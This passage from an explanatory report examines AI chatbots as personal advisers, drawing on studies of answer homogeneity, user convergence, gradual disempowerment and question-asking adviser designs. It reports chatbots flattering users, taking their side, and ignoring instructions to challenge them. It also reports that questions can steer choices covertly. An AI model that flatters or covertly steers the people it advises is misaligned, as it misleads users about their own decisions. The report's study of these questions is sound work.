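| One adviser, some shared faults | 50,000 | About 40,000 wrong | 1% |

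An adviser can make the same mistake with many people even when it gives them different answers. For example, a chatbot that always takes the user's side will tell a husband and wife opposite things about their quarrel.

### How similar the models' answers are

Using several chatbots protects people only if the chatbots make different mistakes. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 language models and used software to score how similar the answers were in meaning. Answers from different models were 71% to 82% similar on average. The researchers also asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, and most answers compared it to a river. They warn that combining several models may not produce real diversity.

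These similarity scores are hard to interpret because any two answers to the same request share a subject and usually a format. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that 20% to 32% of pairs expressing different ideas already scored above 0.8, a level the original study treated as a sign of convergence. Pairs in the original study passed that level two to three times as often, so some extra similarity remains. Schaeffer and colleagues also got more varied answers by changing the instructions. They point out that the original study included no human answers for comparison, and many people might also compare time to a river.

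According to *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), Wenger and Kenett found that models' answers to standard creativity tasks resembled one another much more than people's answers did, even after allowing for differences in how the answers were structured. But creativity tasks reward unusual answers, and good personal advice is often quite ordinary.

*Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from different companies on 5,728 dilemmas from Reddit forums about careers, friendship and the concerns of men and women. The models had to choose between two options in each dilemma, such as moving to a city for a more fulfilling life or staying in a small town for stability. GPT-4o had labelled the main value behind each option. All three models consistently favoured exploration and personal growth over kindness and connection with others.

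One of the models was Chinese and the other two American, so switching to a competing model may not give a user advice based on different values. But the models had to pick an option without explaining it or asking questions, which is not how they normally give advice.

### Whether people's choices become more alike

The best experiment on this question is Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). They gave 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as investing money, forecasting the stock market and deciding how much to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either discussed the decision with an ordinary chatbot or a more flattering one, or went straight to their final choice.

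The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial view than against it. Even so, it brought people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, most of whom had expected the chatbot to push such people further apart.

Some of this convergence was an improvement. On tasks with a right answer, the chatbot made people more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations. Convergence was also greater when the chatbot stated more facts, which suggests that people were learning from it. But choices converged about as much on tasks that depended on people's own preferences. Two people choosing an investment, for example, may reasonably make more similar choices because they learned the same facts, or they may both drift towards the chatbot's attitude to risk. The average effect does not distinguish between these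 two explanations.

Users of the more flattering chatbot converged less. An adviser that agrees with everyone preserves their differences, so making chatbots less sycophantic may make their users more alike.

The AI in the lottery study by Maier and colleagues also preserved the differences between people. It adapted to each user, and the amounts it suggested varied slightly more than human advisers' suggestions did.

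People may also become more alike in how they express themselves. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found in randomised trials that AI help made people's writing more similar and influenced the views they expressed. Someone who uses an AI's wording in an apology or other personal message may also be adopting the AI's account of what happened.

### What the companies can influence

Conlon and Schwardmann reduced convergence just by changing the chatbot's instructions. A company could quickly make a similar change for all its users. If 300 million people ask a chatbot about their health each week and a change in its wording alters what 1% of them do, that affects 3 million people. This can happen without the company intending it, because it has to decide how readily the chatbot recommends a doctor or a separation, and even a careful choice will influence many people.

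People can allow for the bias of an adviser they know. A woman who asks a recently divorced friend whether to leave her husband can take the friend's divorce into account. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) argues that a chatbot seems neutral partly because it has no visible race, gender or class, so users may mistake its advice for what everyone reasonable thinks. They may then not notice that the question is open to dispute.

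A chatbot's bias is also harder for outsiders to see than a newspaper's, because anyone can read the newspaper, but a chatbot gives its advice in private conversations. Researchers can still test for bias by sending the same questions to many models. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no trend towards more flattery over time.

Competition limits what a company can do to users without losing them. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people found the more flattering chatbot less useful and enjoyed it less. Cheng and colleagues found that people prefer flattery to criticism, but the two results are compatible because even the ordinary chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment was flattering. Users can reject only what they notice, though, and someone who receives friendly, sensible advice about a job offer is unlikely to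 notice that the model tends to favour growth over connection.

The influence of AI advisers could extend to politics. In May 2026, 11% of American users of AI companions had used one for help exploring how to vote, and 67% had asked for health and lifestyle advice, according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'*. The survey covered people who use AI for emotional or social purposes, so the figures don't apply to all chatbot users. They also don't measure how many people changed their vote.

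### Whether people stop asking one another

In October 2026, the Social Market Foundation, a British think tank, released a poll of 2,000 British adults on AI and personal advice. According to Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users*, 21% of the adults polled use chatbots for personal guidance, including 42% of those in Generation Z. Of all those who use them this way, 54% found AI more helpful than friends and family, and 30% found it equally helpful.

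The 54% works out to about 11% of all British adults. People who found a chatbot useless would probably have stopped using it, so the remaining users are likely to rate it well. Finding a chatbot more helpful also doesn't mean that someone has stopped talking to friends. The think tank's director says people use AI to rehearse difficult conversations, which may lead them to have ones they would otherwise have avoided.

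People are more loyal to human advisers on practical problems such as debt, benefits and housing. In AdviceUK's *Trusted Advice When It Matters* (2026), 81% of British adults agreed that AI cannot replace a human adviser for complex or sensitive problems. If an AI and a free, independent advice service disagreed, 47% would follow the service and 12% would follow the AI. AdviceUK represents such services, so it has an interest in this result. Of those who had sought free advice, 31% had at least one problem for which they could not get help, were still waiting or had waited more than a month. They might turn to AI because human help is slow or unavailable, in which case the AI may not be replacing an adviser.

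Studies that follow people over time give some evidence that AI takes the place of other people. When Zhao and colleagues blocked ChatGPT users from AI assistants, the participants became less lonely and interacted more with others. This suggests that AI had been replacing some human contact. But they lost access to AI for every purpose, so the result may have little to do with advice. In the three-week trial of a flattering chatbot, people ended up nearly as likely to seek advice from it as from those closest to them. However, in Uswitch's survey, slightly more chatbot users said they now open up more to friends and family than said they open up less.

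SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026) describes another study, which found that the people who confided most in AI companions had the lowest well-being, especially if they had few human contacts. Unhappy people may confide more to begin with, so this does not show that the companions harmed them or replaced other people in their lives.

Replacing a friend's advice with a chatbot's has drawbacks even if the chatbot's answer is better. A woman who asks her sister whether to leave her husband also lets her know that the marriage is in trouble. The sister may offer her a room, or notice later that she has stopped going out. If the woman asks only a chatbot, her sister may not find out that she needs help. The sister also gets less practice giving advice, so she may be less helpful the next time someone asks.

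### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of society without any AI trying to take it. Most of the paper is about the economy and governments, but it also discusses culture, which it defines broadly to include people's beliefs, practices and values.

Ideas have always depended on people to spread them. This limited how harmful an idea could become, because communities that adopted very destructive ways of living tended to fail, and those ways of living disappeared with them. AI can create, select and spread ideas itself, so an idea may now survive without being good for people. AI output also feeds back into training, as developers increasingly use language models to write training text for newer ones, according to *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025).

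Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over many of the roles of advisers, therapists and romantic partners, partly because AI can offer unlimited patience and few people have friends who can. They accept that this is not obviously bad in itself, but they worry that people would be less able to steer their culture away from harmful ideas. People change customs, such as how to raise children or when to forgive a relative, by trying different things and arguing about the results. If most people get their views on these matters from AI, fewer will take part in that process.

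The main criticism is that people would still choose which ideas to adopt. The essay *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that people whom AI exploits will visibly do badly, and that others will copy those who are flourishing. It also argues that, because people are often selfish and incompetent, handing decisions to AI could be very good if the AI is aligned, meaning that it reliably serves people's interests. On this view, the argument being criticised is convincing only if AI is not aligned or a few people gain most of the power.

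Copying people who flourish works only if they live differently from others and their results are visible. It may work for diets, but less well for marriages, because outsiders see little of them. If most people followed similar advice, there would also be fewer alternatives to copy. The reply about alignment depends on what "alignment" means. A model can behave as its developer wants and still give advice that favours personal growth over connection, and people disagree about whether that serves their interests.

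Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects instead that Kulveit and colleagues consider only processes that reinforce the loss of control, and ignore the ways people resist, such as organising against a technology or changing their minds about it. The 81% who think AI can't replace a human adviser are a small sign that such resistance is possible.

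## Whether an adviser can strengthen the judgement of its users

The displacement argument assumes that an AI adviser supplies answers. If the adviser mostly asked questions, users would have no answer to adopt and would have to keep practising their own judgement. The main reply is therefore that an adviser's effect on judgement depends on how it responds, which developers can change.

### Three ways to design an adviser

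Philosophers proposed designs for AI advisers before chatbots could carry them out. *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara and Deckers, 2019) sorts these designs by how much the user has to do. One kind of adviser decides for the user, and another works out what the user's own values imply. Lara and Deckers prefer a third kind, which questions the user's reasoning and leaves the decision to them.

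Lara and Deckers give several reasons not to let a machine deliver moral verdicts. People disagree about which ethical theory it should follow. People who always obeyed it could not revise the values it started with, and a machine built in the nineteenth century might have started with views about slavery and women that most people now reject. People who stop making moral decisions may also become less confident and less skilled at them, which is what the displacement argument assumes about disuse.

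Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) propose the best-known value-applying design in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*. They start from the fact that people often fall short of their own standards. A shopper who cares about animals may buy eggs that don't meet her standards because she has no time to research farms. Their adviser would ask her what she considers right in various situations, derive rules from her answers and rank her options by how well they fit those rules. Experts would add some limits, such as a ban on recommending theft.

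Giubilini and Savulescu argue that this respects autonomy because the advice is always conditional on the user's own principles. They think the advice could also lead people to revise those principles. Someone who wants to do as much good as possible might learn that this means giving half their income to charity. They could then decide to give a third instead, or conclude that the principle demands too much.

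Lara and Deckers doubt that many users would reflect in this way. Users don't need to understand how the advice follows from their values, so if the machine broke, they might decide no better than they did before using it. They may also be less willing to question their values once a seemingly reliable machine has based advice on them. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* adds that people's values often change, and that people may not recognise all the values they hold.

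Lara and Deckers propose a questioning adviser modelled loosely on Socrates. The user first suggests an answer. The adviser then checks the facts behind it, asks what the user means by important words, and points out gaps in the argument. It can describe what the main ethical theories imply, or warn users that they are short of sleep. The user makes the final decision, and the adviser can then help carry it out.

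Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, explains why people can keep their autonomy even when an AI's questions change their minds. He compares the ideal adviser to a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure students consider the important questions but does not try to convert them. Students who change their views do so by answering the questions themselves, so the new views are their own no matter who asked. On Koralus's account, people want judgements they would keep after considering all the questions that matter, and an adviser supports their autonomy if it helps them reach such judgements.

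### One question, three replies

Suppose a woman's partner of six years has accepted a job in another city. To go with him, she would have to leave her own job and live three hours from her father, who is ill. She asks an AI whether she should go.

An adviser that gives verdicts might reply, "Go with him. You have been happy together for six years, you can find similar work there, and your brother lives near your father."

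A value-applying adviser would first ask what matters most to her. If she put the relationship first, her father second and her job third, it might reply: "Given your priorities, the best option is to move and spend every other weekend with your father. Living apart for a year comes second, and staying for good comes last. If your father came first, living apart for a year would be best."

A questioning adviser would ask which way she is leaning and why. Suppose she says she is inclined to go because her partner would be hurt if she stayed. The adviser might reply: "Has he told you that, or are you guessing? Would you still want to go if he said he understood? You also said you would never move away while your father was ill. What has changed?"

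The verdict is the quickest to use, and she can adopt it without weighing anything. The value-applying reply shows that the answer depends on how she ranks her partner and her father. But she may have ranked them in a minute, and the reply is also based on the assumption that every other weekend with her father is enough. The questions could reveal that she is planning a move around a guess about her partner's feelings. They give her the most practice in judgement, but she may end the conversation without an answer, and she can't answer a question about how easily she would find work in a city she doesn't know.

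One chatbot could combine all three designs. It could look up the job market, ask about her priorities, and give its own opinion only after she has given hers.

### What tests have found

In an early experiment, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021, *To Trust or to Think*) tested whether people rely less on an AI if they have time to think before they see its answer. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in each and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestions immediately. Others had to give their own answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table groups these three versions as "delayed".

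| | No AI | Immediate suggestions | Delayed suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Would like to use the system often (out of 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Found the system complex (out of 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Delaying the suggestions reduced reliance on bad advice but did not improve decisions overall. Judging from the figures, when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 67% of the time with a delay and 72% without one, so those who waited probably rejected some good advice too. When the AI was wrong, people who waited for its suggestion still did much worse than people with no AI. Users found the delayed versions more complex, but did not like them significantly less.

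Choosing a career is closer to the decisions people bring to an AI adviser. Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, examined a trial in which young adults spent four days working out a career goal and plan. The researchers randomly assigned some to answer questions in an online form and others to discuss nearly the same questions with GPT-4o. In the larger of the trial's two studies, those who used the chatbot ended up slightly less committed to their plans and slightly more doubtful. They were also more flexible about their careers, and a month later they were exploring a wider range of options.

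So a simple form was somewhat better than a chatbot at helping people settle on a plan. The trial did not assess whether they chose better careers, and settling on a plan isn't always an improvement, because doubt is useful to someone who has chosen badly. Among chatbot users, 91% found the activities at least somewhat engaging and 75% found them at least somewhat enjoyable.

Nepal and colleagues then analysed all 17,930 messages from the conversations. In the larger study, the chatbot had instructions to challenge people gently and not to approve of everything they said, but it challenged them in only 1.2% of its messages and praised or reassured them in 52%. The trial therefore tested a friendly interviewer more than the questioning adviser that Lara and Deckers describe.

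Pressure to decide predicted how people fared, but the praise did not. The chatbot asked each person to choose something about ten times on average, and it usually asked again if they declined. People sounded least certain about the choices they made after this second request. Those who received more of these requests reported more doubt at the end of the study, even after the researchers adjusted for their initial doubt. The pressure may have caused the doubt, but hesitant people also gave the chatbot more reason to ask again.

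In their work on oracle use, Cheng and colleagues distinguish requests for a verdict from requests for help in reaching one. They tried two ways of making chatbots give fewer verdicts. The first was to add the user's goal to the prompt, and models gave fewer verdicts when that goal was to work the matter out alone. When three leading commercial models had to infer the goal themselves, they assumed 47% to 58% of the time that the user wanted a quick answer. The second was to prompt models to think about users' long-term goals, which did not reduce verdicts enough.

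The other remedy was to retrain four smaller models on pairs of replies, so that they favoured the reply that left the judgement to the user. This worked about as well as stating the user's goal. But the retrained models scored lower on software that rates the quality of replies, partly because they asked more clarifying questions. Developers use similar scores in training, so ordinary training may discourage models from leaving the judgement to the user.

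People were less critical than the software. When 198 participants compared replies from the original model with replies from the retrained model, which gave no verdicts, they preferred the retrained model's reply 46% of the time. When asked which reply would better help them develop their own interpretation, they chose the retrained model's 53% of the time, which is not significantly different from half. Cheng and colleagues did not test whether the replies changed how people made decisions or how much they relied on AI.

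None of these studies tested whether people later made better judgements without the AI. The closest evidence comes from the school mathematics experiment, in which a version of GPT-4 designed to protect learning avoided most of the harm that the ordinary version caused. Mathematics has right answers that a tutor can guide students towards, so this result may not apply to decisions about a marriage.

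### What companies and lawmakers require

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents describing how their models should behave. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude should encourage independent thinking and respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. Claude may let people rely on it in ways they would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code, for example, may not want to learn programming. Under the October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, models should support users' relationships with other people and avoid encouraging emotional reliance.

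The career study gives a reason to check whether models follow such rules. GPT-4o mostly kept to countable limits, such as replying in no more than two sentences, but did not follow the instruction to challenge people. However, companies train their models to follow these documents, which may work better than prompt instructions. Anthropic's measurements of sycophancy show how often Claude gives in to or flatters people who ask for guidance, but not how often it helps them reason for themselves.

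Nepal and colleagues recommend replacing vague rules with ones that someone can check against transcripts. Instead of telling a chatbot "do not be overly agreeable", developers could allow it one phrase of praise per reply, and none in a reply that asks for a decision. A second model could supply one counterargument per conversation. A similar rule for personal advice might require the chatbot to ask what the user thinks before it recommends ending a relationship.

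Some US states regulate AI therapy directly. An Illinois law of August 2025 bars companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, and bars therapists from letting AI make treatment decisions on its own. The law probably does not cover a general-purpose chatbot that discusses a user's marriage without claiming to provide therapy. Because the law governs who may provide therapy, it has little effect on whether a chatbot gives its users verdicts or helps them think.

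### Objections to an adviser that asks questions

Companies may have little reason to offer such an adviser if people prefer direct answers. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that companies earn more when users keep coming back and rarely find out whether a conversation helped anyone in the long run. They want every provider to offer an optional mode that aims at long-term well-being. Users could choose a "concierge" that does what they ask, a "collaborator" that thinks with them or a "coach" that challenges them. Developers would judge the mode by later outcomes, such as whether people regretted their decisions. But regret may come months after a conversation and have many other causes, so it is hard to use in training.

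An optional mode may also miss the people who need it most. Lara concedes in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2021) that constant questioning will confuse and discourage some users, and will suit mainly those who already believe in examining their lives. The meal experiment partly supports this worry. When the AI was wrong, delaying its suggestions helped everyone find the right ingredient, but only people who enjoy demanding thought became significantly better at also choosing the best replacement.

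Refusing to answer can also be paternalistic. An adult who asks for an opinion on her relationship may reasonably resent a chatbot that withholds one to give her more practice. Anderson and colleagues respond that a chatbot can challenge its users without being paternalistic if it explains why and lets them overrule it. A user who has heard the chatbot's questions and still wants a verdict should then get one. Asking for the user's own answer first is a milder approach, because it delays the adviser's opinion without withholding it.

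The case for questioning users is much weaker in an emergency, when even a short delay can be dangerous. A man with crushing chest pain needs the chatbot to tell him to call an ambulance, and a woman whose partner has tried to strangle her needs to hear that her life may be in danger. Questions are still useful in less urgent medical cases, where they can make the advice itself more accurate, as they did in Google's symptom study. When a decision involves both facts and values, an adviser can state the facts directly and ask only about what the person cares about.

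Questions can steer people as much as verdicts do. A chatbot that asks a woman what she would miss if she left her partner, but never what she would miss if she stayed, favours staying without ever recommending it. A verdict would at least give her a position to argue with. Koralus accepts that questions can manipulate, and says that an adviser must itself aim to help the user reach a judgement that would survive further questions. Lara would have the adviser test only people's facts, concepts and reasoning, and not promote any values. But the adviser still has to choose which weakness to point out first, and that choice can favour one side.

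An adviser can steer people by accident too. *Reflecti-Mate* (2026) presents a chatbot that asks people about their feelings, their past experience and the practical constraints on a decision. When somebody says much more about one of these than the others, the chatbot changes the subject to restore the balance. *Why This and Not That?* (Tarvirdians, Hung and Oertel, 2026) tested that policy with 62 people facing major life decisions. Just before the chatbot would have changed the subject, it described the imbalance and asked them to explain it.

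In 28% of the 232 cases, people said they had deliberately focused on what mattered most to them. In another 20%, they recognised a habit of their own, such as explaining away negative feelings. In 7%, they could not give a reason. Changing the subject might help someone who avoids their feelings, but it would distract another person from what they had good reason to consider most important. The chatbot could not distinguish between these people using only the pattern of their answers.

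Tarvirdians and colleagues' method offers a partial remedy, because users can see why the chatbot suggests changing the subject and can choose what to discuss next. But it can't reveal considerations that neither the user nor the chatbot has identified. *AI Moral Enhancement* criticises proposals for moral advisers for overlooking that people already improve their moral views by discussing them with one another. A questioning adviser could encourage such discussions. The woman deciding whether to move could answer several of its questions just by asking her partner how he would feel if she stayed.
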